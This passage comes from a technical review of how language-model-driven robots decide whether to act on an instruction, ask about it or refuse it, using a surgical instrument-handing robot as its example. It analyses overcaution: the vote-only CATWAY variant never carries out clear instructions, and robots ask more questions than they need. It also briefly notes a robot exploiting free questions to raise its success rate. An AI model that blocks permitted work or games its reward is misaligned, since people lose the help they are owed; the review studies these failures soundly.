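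These scores suggest that asking helped, but the study did not measure how well Gemini judged its own understanding. It also dates from early 2025, so its results may not apply to current models. A designer should therefore check a model's ratings against labelled instructions before relying on them.

### Setting the cut-off with conformal prediction

All of these signals need a cut-off that determines when the robot asks for clarification. Conformal prediction derives the cut-off from labelled examples, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. The method uses a model's scores to build a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses.

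Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced this approach for robots that plan with language models. Their system, KnowNo, remains a common point of reference, and *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) opens its review of ambiguous instructions with it. KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a written description of the scene, and proposes four possible actions, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
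2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter becomes that action's score. Scoring a single letter avoids a problem with scoring whole sentences, whose probability depends heavily on their length.
3. Before the robot goes into use, people label the right action in a set of calibration scenarios. Ren and colleagues used 400. The software records how high the right action scored in each.
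4. The designer chooses a success rate, such as 85%. The software sets the cut-off so that the right action reached it in at least 85% of the calibration scenarios.
5. In use, the robot keeps every action that reaches the cut-off. If exactly one survives, the robot carries it out. If more than one survives, it asks the person to choose.

The software subtracts the right action's score from 1 in each of the N calibration scenarios, so a high result means the model gave the right action a low probability. It then sorts the results from smallest to largest. For an allowed error rate ε, q is the value at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The robot keeps every action with a score of at least 1 − q. With 400 scenarios and an error rate of 15%, q is the 341st value.

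Suppose q is 0.8, so the cut-off is 0.2. The surgeon asks for the clamp, and the scores are 0.50 for long curved, 0.30 for short curved, 0.10 for long straight, 0.06 for short straight and 0.04 for an unlisted option. Both curved clamps score above the cut-off, so the robot asks, "Long or short?" If the stage of the operation had raised the long curved clamp's score to 0.85, only that clamp would have been above the cut-off, and the robot would have fetched it without asking.

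### What the guarantee covers

With this cut-off, the surviving actions include the right one in at least 85% of new scenarios. If the person always picks the right action when the robot offers it, the robot also chooses correctly at least 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues make the cut-off slightly stricter than the basic formula gives, so that the 85% guarantee holds for their specific calibration set with 99% probability.

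The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model tends to give the right action lower scores, which lowers the cut-off, so more actions pass it and the robot asks more questions. For example, GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E over A and B. It still met an 85% target in kitchen scenarios, but it needed help in 86% of them, compared with 67% for the researchers' main model, PaLM-2L.

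Even with the better model, the robot asked a lot of questions. In an office kitchen, a real robot that used KnowNo chose the right plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked. It completed the task in only 76% of trials because it sometimes failed to carry out the right plan, which the guarantee doesn't cover. When another robot sorted toy food in several steps, with a target success rate of 75%, it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. The researchers had built ambiguity into these scenarios, so a robot with clearer instructions would probably ask less.

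The 85% is also an average over all scenarios, so a robot could meet the target and still fail much more often on a rare but dangerous type of instruction. The target does not limit unneeded questions either, since a robot that asked every time and received correct answers would meet it.

The guarantee also depends on three conditions outside the model:

- The written description of the scene has to be correct. If the vision program leaves out the long curved clamp, the model cannot propose it by name.
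- The person has to answer correctly. A surgeon who is concentrating on a bleeding vessel may say "yes" to the wrong clamp.
- New scenarios have to come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, which roughly means the same mix of instructions, objects and situations.

The last condition is the easiest to break without noticing. A hospital might calibrate the robot on gallbladder operations and then use it in vascular surgery, where the clamps are different and the surgeon gives shorter instructions. The software would still apply the old cut-off, but the 85% would no longer be mathematically guaranteed. Derner points out that the guarantee does not hold when the domain changes.

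The hospital would then need new labelled scenarios. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 scenarios for single-step tasks, and four hours for tasks with several steps. The hospital could manage that much work, but someone would have to recognise that the setting had changed.

### A detector for surgical instructions

Davila and colleagues applied conformal prediction to instructions for surgical robots. Their detector classifies the instruction itself as ambiguous or clear, whereas KnowNo chooses between actions.

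Five evaluators, each a language model with a different prompt, rate the instruction from 0 (completely clear) to 10 (highly ambiguous). One reasons step by step through the parts of the instruction. The other four look for particular problems:

- linguistic ambiguity, such as an "it" that could refer to several things
- contextual ambiguity, where the instruction relies on unstated facts about the operation
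- procedural ambiguity, where the order of steps or a value is missing
- safety-critical ambiguity, where a misunderstanding could injure the patient.

The researchers labelled 40 calibration instructions as ambiguous or clear. For a new instruction, the software averages the five ratings and measures how far that is from the typical average of each group. It adds half the variance of the ratings to each distance, so disagreement among the evaluators makes the instruction less typical of both groups.

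Next, the software calculates what share of each group's calibration examples were at least as untypical as the new instruction. If the share is 10% or less, it rules that group out. If only "clear" remains, the robot can act. If only "ambiguous" remains, or both groups do, or neither does, the robot can ask for clarification.

The test used another 40 instructions, 20 clear and 20 ambiguous. With Llama 3.2, a small model with 11 billion parameters, the detector correctly classified 16 of the ambiguous instructions and 12 of the clear ones, an accuracy of 70%. With the slightly larger Gemma 3, it correctly classified 17 ambiguous and 16 clear instructions, an accuracy of 82.5%.

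Detection was weaker for safety-critical ambiguity, which matters most. With either model, the detector found only three of the five instructions with this kind of ambiguity (60%), while with Gemma 3 it found all five linguistic ambiguities. Because the test contained only five examples of each type, the true detection rate for safety-critical ambiguity could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The overall rates for Gemma 3 are also uncertain, with plausible ranges of about 62% to 97% for ambiguous instructions and 56% to 94% for clear ones.

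The results by type also don't match the totals. They add up to 12 detected ambiguities for Llama 3.2, where the total is 16, and 16 for Gemma 3, where the total is 17. The test supports the general idea, but a hospital could not use it to decide whether the detector is safe.

The calibration set is also small, with 40 examples. If they divide evenly into two groups of 20, one unusual example can shift a group's share by about five percentage points, which is half the 10% limit.

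Davila and colleagues suggest that contextual and safety-critical ambiguities are harder to detect because the models have little information beyond the text. A detector for the instrument-handing robot would therefore also need a list of what is on the tray.

### Why most questions could be unneeded

Half of the instructions in the test were ambiguous. The share might be much lower in an operating room, which would change how the same detector performs there.

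Suppose a surgeon gives the robot 100 instructions, of which 10 are ambiguous. At the Gemma 3 rates, the detector flags 85% of the ambiguous instructions, or 8.5 on average, and wrongly flags 20% of the 90 clear ones, or 18. The robot therefore asks 26 or 27 questions, of which only about a third are needed. The detector also misses one or two ambiguous instructions, which the robot carries out by guessing what the surgeon meant.

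The table shows how the results change with the number of ambiguous instructions.

| Ambiguous instructions per 100 | Needed questions | Unneeded questions | Share of questions that are needed | Missed ambiguities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (as in the test) | 42.5 | 10 | 81% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 18 | 32% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 19.6 | 8% | 0.3 |

When ambiguity is rare, a designer can reduce unneeded questions most by making the detector flag fewer clear instructions. If 10 of every 100 instructions are ambiguous, a detector that catches all 10 but also flags 20% of the clear ones will ask 28 questions, of which 36% are needed. A detector that catches 85% of the ambiguous instructions and flags only 5% of the clear ones will ask 13 questions, of which 65% are needed. But if the designer only raises the threshold for asking, the robot will also miss more ambiguous instructions.

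Nobody knows what share of requests to a robot that hands over surgical instruments would be ambiguous, and it depends on what counts as ambiguous. Surgeons' requests for instruments are often non-specific, as Raheem and colleagues found, yet human assistants usually cope. A detector that used only the wording might flag most of those requests, while one that also tracked the operation might flag very few.

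### What people ask about

People do not ask about every ambiguity either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 written conversations from a Minecraft building game. One player, the architect, could see the target structure and gave instructions to the builder, who placed the blocks.

The human builders rarely asked which object or place the architect meant. The conversations contained 16 phrases, such as "the red end", that could refer to more than one thing in the game world, and the builders did not directly ask about any of them. They often asked about the task, for example what colour the blocks should be or which way the blocks should face. They also placed blocks first and then checked with a question such as "like that?"

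Language models did the reverse, with more questions about which object or place the architect meant and fewer about the task. They never acted first and then checked. The best model produced a relevant question for 5 of the 16 ambiguous phrases.

These counts are tiny, and one person judged which questions were relevant. The models were fairly small or old by current standards. The prompt told them to ask whenever an instruction might be unclear, so the comparison does not show how often they would ask without being told to.

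The human players sometimes stayed silent when they should have asked for clarification. In one conversation, the architect wanted a block on each side of "the previous one". The builder guessed which block that was, got it wrong, and had to redo the work. A model given the same instruction asked which of two readings the architect meant.

Madge and colleagues found that in many other cases the ambiguity made no practical difference. When an architect said "that's perfect", the builder did not need to know exactly what "that" referred to. A detector that flagged every phrase with two possible meanings would interrupt people over remarks like this.

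Guessing and then checking works well in Minecraft because a misplaced block is easy to move. A surgical robot could do the same for movements that are easy to reverse, such as turning a lamp slightly and asking "like that?" It should not guess which clamp the surgeon needs for a bleeding vessel, because fetching the wrong one would delay the surgeon and may endanger the patient.

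## Deciding whether to act, ask or refuse

Whether a robot should ask before acting depends on how much harm a mistake could do, as well as on how sure the robot is of what the person means. If it is 90% sure which towel to fetch, it should fetch it without asking, because someone can send it back for another. If it is 90% sure which blood vessel to cut, it should ask first, because the patient may bleed to death if it cuts the wrong one.

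People also seem to weigh uncertainty and the possible harm from a mistake, at least to some extent, when deciding whether to act or ask. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, had 120 people imagine receiving an instruction and rate how likely they would be to act on it or ask about it. In a low-stakes scenario, a friend wanted a pot from one of several closed cabinets. In a high-stakes one, the participant might break down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. On a 100-point scale, having two possible actions instead of one raised the ratings for asking by about 20 points, and a third made no further difference. Higher stakes raised them by only about 4 points. Participants only imagined these choices, so people might give the stakes more weight when they can do real damage.

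In another experiment, 125 people chose how to answer questions such as "What drinks do you have?" They often asked what kind of drink the customer wanted if they didn't know and the list was long, but tended to read out the whole list if it was short. Similarly, a robot could hold out both curved clamps and let the surgeon take one, if that was quicker than asking.

### The expected-cost rule

A robot using decision theory first estimates the probability of each condition the instruction might be in. For each action, it multiplies the loss under each condition by that condition's probability and adds up the results to get the expected loss. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss.

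Suppose asking a question carries a penalty of 1, fetching the wrong towel 2 and making a wrong cut 100. If a robot is 90% sure it has understood the instruction, fetching the towel has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. This is lower than the penalty for asking, so the robot should fetch the towel. Cutting has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the robot should ask before it cuts.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

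Horvitz assigned values to acting, asking and doing nothing, both for when the user wanted help and for when the user did not. An unwanted question usually bothers people less than an unwanted action, but people who want the action would rather not answer a question first. These values produce two thresholds for the probability that the user wants help. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one.

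The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action does more harm, so LookOut should require stronger evidence before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so LookOut should act on weaker evidence. A surgeon trying to stop a bleed is both concentrating and in a hurry, so a designer can't assume that urgency always calls for fewer questions.

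Horvitz's rule treats each decision separately, but a conversation can run over several turns, and each answer gives the robot new information. Researchers on spoken dialogue have therefore used partially observable Markov decision processes, which plan a series of actions when the true state is hidden. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, explains that this suits speech because recognition errors are common and no system can detect them all, so the state of the conversation is always uncertain.

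In *Spoken Dialog Management for Robots*, Roy, Pineau and Thrun (2000) treated the person's intention as the hidden state. With equally noisy speech, their robot made fewer mistakes than one whose planner did not allow for a hidden state. It also adjusted its strategy automatically as speech recognition got worse.

A recent system for robot arms, *MIGU* (2026), reduces the planning to one step. The robot keeps the most likely interpretations of an instruction until their probabilities add up to at least 90%. It then compares the value of acting on the most likely one with the value of asking a yes-or-no question about a feature such as shape or position. It can ask only once and then has to act. The value of acting is the probability of the most likely interpretation multiplied by a fixed reward for success. Any failed action earns a reward of zero, whether the robot brings the wrong towel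 or cuts the wrong vessel, so a surgical robot would also need a penalty for each kind of failure.

### The costs in CATWAY

CATWAY, the system that Derner published in November 2026, gives different errors different costs. It sorts instructions into four conditions:

- **Clear:** the robot can carry out the instruction, the safety rules allow it, and it has only one admissible reading.
- **Ambiguous:** it has several such readings, like "give me the clamp" with four clamps on the tray.
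- **Infeasible:** it needs an object, a place or an ability that the robot lacks.
- **Unsafe:** its literal reading breaks a safety rule, or the speaker has no authority to give it.

The robot should carry out a clear instruction, ask about an ambiguous one, and refuse an infeasible or unsafe one. A loss matrix gives the cost of each action under each condition:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
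|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for asking an unneeded question about a clear instruction is 1. Carrying out an unsafe instruction is 20 times as bad, so its penalty is 20. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2 because the person may insist and the robot may then give in. The extra 1 corresponds to a robot that gives in once in every 20 times, since 20 × 1/20 = 1.

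In the matrix, asking about an ambiguous instruction has a penalty of 0, although the surgeon still has to stop and answer. Acting on any ambiguous instruction has a penalty of 5, whatever the robot might damage.

### From costs to thresholds

The matrix determines how sure the robot has to be before it acts. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability p and ambiguous with probability 1 − p. Acting has an expected loss of 5(1 − p), and asking has an expected loss of p. Acting has the lower expected loss when 5(1 − p) < p, so p must be greater than 5/6, or about 83%.

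If an instruction is either "clear", with probability p, or "unsafe", the expected penalty is 20(1 − p) for acting and p + 2(1 − p) for asking. Acting is therefore better only when p is greater than 18/19, or about 95%. If the alternative to "clear" is "infeasible", the threshold is only 2/3, because trying something impossible carries a smaller penalty.

When all four conditions are possible, the robot acts if the probability of "clear" is greater than the sum of 5 times the probability of "ambiguous", 2 times that of "infeasible" and 18 times that of "unsafe".

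Two requests for the long curved clamp show the difference this makes. In both, the robot gives "clear" a probability of 0.90. For the first request, the remaining doubt is mostly about which clamp the surgeon means, with 0.08 for ambiguous, 0.01 for infeasible and 0.01 for unsafe:

- Acting costs 0.08 × 5 + 0.01 × 3 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.63.
- Asking costs 0.90 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.93.

The robot hands over the clamp. For the second request, it has seen something brush against the tray, and the clamp may no longer be sterile. The probabilities are now 0.05 for ambiguous and 0.05 for unsafe:

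- Acting costs 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.25.
- Asking costs 0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.00.

This time the robot asks, whereas a single threshold on the probability of "clear" would treat both requests the same way. Refusing either request would have an expected loss above 3.7, because both instructions are probably fine.

When the robot is unsure whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, it asks if the probability of "unsafe" is between about 5% and 60%, and refuses if it is higher. It never refuses if the instruction could only be clear or ambiguous, because asking carries a smaller penalty than refusing in either case.

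After asking a question, CATWAY adds the surgeon's reply to the instruction and estimates the probabilities again. It cannot ask a second question, so it must then act or refuse even if the reply is ambiguous.

### How well CATWAY performed

CATWAY's calibrated probabilities come from ten repeated answers and one set of ratings, so each decision takes eleven model calls. The calibration formula was fitted to household instructions, and Derner used it unchanged in every test.

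The tests used three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. Derner compared CATWAY with three simpler ways of using the same models. With a direct prompt, the model chooses between acting, asking and refusing. With a cost-aware prompt, it makes the same choice but is also given the loss matrix. An unguarded agent writes the robot a plan, which may start with a question or a refusal.

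The table gives the average loss per instruction. The "new robots" are an arm in a production cell and an indoor delivery robot. The navigation instructions come from a smart-home test by other researchers.

| Method | Model calls | Household (441 instructions) | New robots (181) | Navigation (198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| CATWAY-Lite | 2 | 0.325 | 0.073 | 0.126 |
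| Conformal rule | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Cost-aware prompt | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Unguarded agent | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Direct prompt | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

On household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28, equivalent to 28 unneeded questions per 100 instructions. The three simpler methods had average losses of 0.57 to 0.83. CATWAY's loss was significantly lower than each of theirs in all six model set-ups.

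CATWAY's advantage was less consistent in the other two tests. It did significantly better in 9 of 18 comparisons in the test with new robots and in 10 of 18 in the test with navigation instructions, and it never did significantly worse. Against the cost-aware prompt, it did significantly better with only two of the six set-ups in each test. A designer with a model that reasons well could sensibly start with that prompt, which needs only one call.

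CATWAY also had an advantage over the simpler methods because it had learned from 432 labelled examples, while they had used none. A fairer comparison is with the conformal rule, which Derner calibrated on the same examples and which is a version of the method behind KnowNo. CATWAY had a lower average loss than the conformal rule on household instructions, but the two did not differ significantly in the other tests.

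CATWAY achieved its lower loss partly by being more cautious. It asked questions about 29% of the household instructions, although only about 20% were ambiguous, and it immediately carried out 72% of the clear ones, compared with 92% for the direct prompt. The added caution is worthwhile under this loss matrix, but it might not be for a surgeon who gives mostly clear instructions.

CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any of the six set-ups, although that is too few cases to show that it never would. Each of the three simpler methods carried out between one and four unsafe instructions in 852 decisions (142 in each set-up). Even with a penalty of 20 each, these errors add little to the averages, so CATWAY's advantage came mostly from handling the other instructions better.

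The models in these tests read descriptions of scenes, and no robot moved. A script answered the models' questions, an AI assistant drafted the instructions for the new robots, and one person checked the labels. The results therefore support the decision rule for written instructions, but they do not cover misheard words or a camera that fails to detect a clamp.

### Why votes alone can stop a robot from acting

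Derner tested a version that skips the call for ratings and estimates the probabilities from the ten answers alone. With two of the six set-ups, this version carried out no clear instructions in any test.

The problem arises because the ten answers are often unanimous. Depending on the set-up, all ten agreed for 74% to 98% of the household instructions used for fitting. An instruction may be unclear even when all ten answers are "clear", so the software assigns a small probability, x, to each of the other three conditions. It learns x from the labelled examples.

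When all ten answers are "clear", each of the other three conditions still has some probability x. With the published loss matrix, acting then has an expected loss of 5x + 3x + 20x = 28x. Asking has an expected loss of 1, because "clear" contributes 1 − 3x and the other conditions contribute 3x. The robot therefore acts only if x is below 1/28, or about 3.6%. If x is larger, the robot asks even after ten "clear" answers, and it never acts because no vote is more favourable.

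By Derner's fitted values, x without reasoning is about 3.8% for the Gemma 4 model, 4.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 3.4% for GPT-6 Luna, the last of which is just low enough to act. Differences this small could easily have been reversed with another set of examples.

The extra caution made some sense for household instructions, where 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. With the new robots, all 42 such votes were right, but the robot would still have asked about every one. On the navigation instructions, the vote-only version had an average loss of 0.49 with each model, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 for CATWAY.

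The ratings solve the problem because they can differ between two instructions that both received ten votes for "clear". A reasoning step also helped by making the votes more accurate, which reduced x. The conformal rule avoids this particular failure too, because it has the robot act whenever only "clear" passes the cut-off.

After installing a robot, a hospital could watch for the same failure by tracking how often surgeons answer its questions with "Yes, as I said". A high rate probably means the robot is asking about instructions that were already clear. Derner suggests monitoring this rate but has not tested it as a warning sign.

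### Who should set the costs

The numbers in the loss matrix are value judgements. Derner calls them a stated preference and did not ask the operators of a real robot for their preferences. Horvitz let users of LookOut set the values or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold may be easier, but it still implies a judgement about how bad each outcome is, and the person may not realise what that judgement is.

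Only the ratios between the harms affect the robot's choice. If the surgeon is so busy that a question does ten times the usual harm, but a wrong clamp does too, the robot should be just as ready to ask as before. A designer can therefore ask people how many unneeded questions they would accept to prevent one wrong clamp. If the answer is C, the robot should act when the probability of "clear" is greater than C/(C + 1). Derner's matrix sets C to 5, which gives the threshold of 5/6.

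The answer will depend on the task, so one number can't cover all ambiguous instructions. For a towel, people might accept one unneeded question to prevent two mistakes, which makes C equal to 0.5 and the threshold 33%. For a cut, they might accept 100 unneeded questions to prevent one mistake, which makes the threshold 99%. A robot that handled both would need a separate matrix for each.

The surgeon should probably not be the only one to decide how much weight the robot gives to interruptions and errors. The surgeon has to deal with the interruptions, but the patient suffers most of the harm from a wrong action, so a surgeon who is tired of questions might give errors too little weight. Surgeons could estimate how disruptive a question is at each stage of an operation, while the hospital's patient-safety staff decide how much weight to give each harm. The robot should not be able to change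 either set of values.

A wrong cost can lead to bad decisions even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose the hospital enters 20 for an unsafe action whose real cost is 100, and the robot assigns a probability of 96% to "clear" and 4% to "unsafe". It calculates an expected cost of 0.80 for acting and 1.04 for asking, so it acts. The real expected cost of acting is 4.00, nearly four times that of asking. With the correct cost, the robot would have needed a probability of about 99% for "clear" before acting.

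Errors in the other direction make the robot ask unnecessary questions. If a question is really twice as burdensome as the hospital thinks, the robot should act on a possibly ambiguous instruction at 71% confidence rather than wait for 83%.

Derner recalculated CATWAY's decisions for ten other penalty matrices. With the new robots, its average loss stayed between 0.050 and 0.091 as the penalty for an unsafe action varied from 5 to 100. This is encouraging for hospitals that want different penalties, because they can change the matrix without refitting the probabilities. But Derner used each matrix both to make the decisions and to score them, so the test does not measure the harm a wrong matrix would do.

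### Looking before asking

A robot can sometimes resolve uncertainty about an instruction without a person's help. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) describes CLUE, a system that enables a four-legged Spot robot to search its surroundings for missing information. The robot can move, inspect, grasp and place things, search its own map and report an answer, but it cannot ask questions during the task.

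In one task, the robot had to find the barrel with hazardous contents, without knowing where the barrels were or what the hazard was. It built a map as it moved and identified three possible barrels. One turned out not to be a barrel. The other two were under tarps, so the robot pulled the tarps off and read the signs underneath. After each discovery, a language model updated a list of what the robot had confirmed, ruled out and still needed to find out.

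The researchers tried 15 tasks, once each, in two indoor areas and one outdoor area. CLUE succeeded in 13 (86.7%). A robot given step-by-step instructions succeeded in 14 (93.3%), and one that planned from the map without checking whether it was right succeeded in only 3 (20%). CLUE's lead over the robot that did not check its map is convincing, but 15 tasks are too few to show whether step-by-step instructions work better than CLUE.

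CLUE took an average of 223 seconds per task, compared with 175 seconds with step-by-step instructions. A surgeon could not wait nearly four minutes for a clamp, but a robot at the operating table has much less to search. If gauze hides part of the tray, tilting a camera might take a second and would not interrupt anyone. Lifting the gauze would take longer and might disturb something sterile.

Looking helps only when the answer is something the robot can see. When one person told CLUE's robot, "I need something to carry my robot outside," it suggested a packing box, but the right answer was a cart. A short question might have prevented this misunderstanding. Similarly, a better view of the tray can show the robot that there are four clamps, but not which one the surgeon wants.

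CATWAY's matrix has no row for taking another look, but a designer could add one. Its cost would be the delay plus the expected cost of the robot's next decision. If a quick look is likely to settle the matter, looking will usually cost less than asking a question. If the robot has already seen the whole tray, another look would only add delay.

### When the robot lacks the skill

Sometimes an instruction is clear but the robot can't carry it out. CATWAY would refuse such an instruction as infeasible. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot arm that can instead ask a person to show it how to do the task.

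The robot generates ten possible movements. A second neural network predicts what the camera would see after each one, and a vision-language model describes each predicted result, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The model then chooses the description that best fits the instruction, or "none of the above".

Conformal prediction sets the cut-off, and the robot acts or asks as it would with KnowNo. But if "none of the above" is the only option left, the robot asks a person to take control and correct its movement. It later learns from these corrections.

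This fills a gap in KnowNo, which can choose the right plan without checking whether the arm can carry it out. It also avoids pointless questions, such as asking "Straight or curved?" when all ten movements would drop the clamp.

The model can still be overconfident when all the movements look alike. If a person says "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and every movement leads to the right-hand hole, the model tends to choose one and ignore the possibility that the person is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list the possible intentions first and judge the movements separately for each one. The model is then more likely to choose "none of the above" when the robot cannot reach the left-hand hole.

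Yuan and colleagues tested their system on a real robot arm that had to put a cup in one of two bins. They compared it with an earlier system that also chose between predicted movements but was not calibrated. On 20 ambiguous instructions, the earlier system completed 10 and chose a movement that failed on 8. The new system completed 13, correctly asked for physical help with 5, and failed on 2. This is a large reduction in wrong actions, but 20 trials is a small sample.

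After the robot learned from people's corrections, its successes on ambiguous instructions rose from 13 to 16, but its failures also rose from 2 to 4, and its requests for physical help fell from 5 to 0. By the expected-cost rule, the robot did better before it learned if a failure is more than two and a half times as bad as a request for help. These numbers are too small to establish that learning makes a robot overconfident, but they show why a success rate alone is not enough to judge one.

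Physically correcting a robot takes much more effort than answering its questions. In the cup task, people had to intervene in 6% of the robot's steps, with each question counted as one step. This compares with 10% when a person watched and stepped in whenever it seemed necessary, and 16% when the robot requested help because several copies of its control network produced conflicting movements.

A surgeon could not stop mid-operation to guide the robot's arm. If the robot cannot grip a clamp safely, it should say so at once so that a nurse can hand over the clamp instead. The robot could then learn the grip from demonstrations after the operation. The hospital would need to recalibrate the robot before the next operation, as Yuan and colleagues do after each round of learning.

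## Training a model to ask

CATWAY and KnowNo use a rule outside the model to decide whether the robot asks. A designer can instead train the model to choose between moving and asking. The designer sets the threshold for asking indirectly, through the examples the model copies or the rewards it receives.

### Why demonstrations teach a robot to act

Most vision-language-action models are trained to imitate the movements of a human operator. The demonstrations contain no examples of waiting, and Jang and colleagues note that some teams even delete the moments when the robot stands still.

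Suppose an operator records a demonstration of "give me the clamp" with four clamps on the tray. The operator knows which clamp to fetch and guides the arm to it. The recording contains the movement but not the reason for choosing that clamp, so the model learns to reach for a clamp without asking which one.

A model can learn to act without using the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model trained on camera images alone that succeeded in 44.6% of runs across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that also received instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that a model could usually infer the task from the images.

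Adding examples of waiting solves only part of the problem, because a model can learn to recognize non-instructions without learning to check whether an instruction makes sense in the scene. Jang and colleagues retrained a model after replacing 15% of its training instructions with empty text, neutral remarks or random letters, each paired with staying still. They did this three times with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. The retrained models never completed a task in 1,800 runs with these kinds of input. But when an instruction named an object that was not there, they still completed some other task in 66% to 70% of runs.

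If every training example with the word "clamp" leads to a question, a robot may ask which clamp the speaker means even when the tray holds only one. The training data also needs examples that use the same words in scenes where the meaning is clear.

### Rewarding useful questions

Reinforcement learning scores the actions a model tries and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, used this method to train a simulated household robot.

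A typical instruction was "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", given in a home with two red cups, two green ones and a white one. The robot had to find the cups and work out which one the person wanted, asking as few questions as possible. At each step, it chose one of 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up a named object, or wrote a question about the object's appearance, location or size. A simulated user answered yes or no.

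To reward good questions, the researchers needed a way to recognise them. They gave a language model, Llama 3, a written description of each home and the target object. It listed the subgoals of the task and all the question sequences that would identify the target. During training, the robot received:

- 10 points for completing the task
- 2.5 points for reaching a subgoal, such as picking up the right cup
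- up to 1 point in total for useful questions, divided by the number needed
- a penalty of 0.05 for each question beyond the number needed
- a penalty of 0.01 for each step.

The table compares the trained robot with the alternatives that also had to explore the home. The "new tasks" took place in new homes and required more questions than the training tasks.

| Method | Success in new homes | Success on new tasks | Questions asked per question needed (homes / tasks) |
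|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 / 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted, with text descriptions and examples | 61.8% | 49.2% | 3.2 / 2.2 |
| Small model trained by imitation | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 / 0.8 |
| Same small model trained by reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 / 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning clearly worked best, but the comparison has limits. GPT-4o is old by current standards. When given a complete written description of the home and some examples, it succeeded in more than 94% of both kinds of test. Much of its difficulty therefore came from finding and recognising the objects. The imitation model learned from about 40,000 recorded runs, while the reinforcement learning model had 50 million steps of practice.

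The reward for useful questions was essential. A robot rewarded only for completing the task never learned to complete it, and one also rewarded for subgoals succeeded in only 34.9% of runs in new homes. A robot that could not ask questions succeeded in 33.7%, about the rate expected from picking a cup at random.

But the successful robot asked more than twice as many questions as it needed. The low penalty for asking probably contributed. An extra question lowered the reward by 0.06 points, including the penalty for the step it took, while completing the task earned 10. Training also discounted later rewards by 1% per step, which took off roughly another 0.1. Even so, an extra question raised the expected reward if it improved the chance of success by about 2 percentage points.

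### What a question should cost

The penalty for each question determines how sure the robot must be before it acts. Suppose the instrument-handing robot scores 1 point for the right clamp, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses c points for each question. If it is right about the clamp with probability p, acting scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. If one question always identifies the right clamp, asking scores 1 − c. A robot that learns to maximise its score will therefore ask when p is below 1 − c/2.

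This works much like CATWAY's loss matrix, except that it also penalizes necessary questions. In an invented set of 100 requests, the robot's confidence about the clamp is 99% in 50 cases, 90% in 30, 70% in 15 and 40% in 5. The table shows what the robot would do at different penalties for asking.

| Charge per question | Acts if at least this sure | Questions per 100 requests | Wrong clamps per 100 requests |
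|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 20 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 0 | 11 |

If the penalty for asking is too low, the robot asks about everything. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 100 questions for each wrong clamp avoided. The robot never asks if the penalty is too high, even when it is probably wrong.

The penalty for asking matters less when the robot has no reason to prefer one clamp. If two clamps are equally likely, the average reward for guessing is 0, so asking is better whenever the penalty is below 1.

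Researchers have set very different penalties for asking questions. *ESearch-R1* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated robot that could ask, search its memory or walk around to find an object. Success added 1 point and failure subtracted 0.1. The penalty for a question started at 0.5 and rose with each further question, while walking subtracted 1 point per unit of distance. Asking could therefore raise the robot's score by saving a short walk. At a surgical tray, where asking saves no walking, the same penalties would make the robot guess whenever it was at least 55% sure.

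Some questions should also carry a larger penalty than others. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ask When It Pays* that if questions carry no penalty, a robot searching for an object can raise its success rate by repeatedly asking for directions. They set penalties ranging from 0.103 for confirming that a visible object is the target to 0.240 for asking the route. A successful search scores 1 with no questions, 0.79 after one route question and 0.38 after four.

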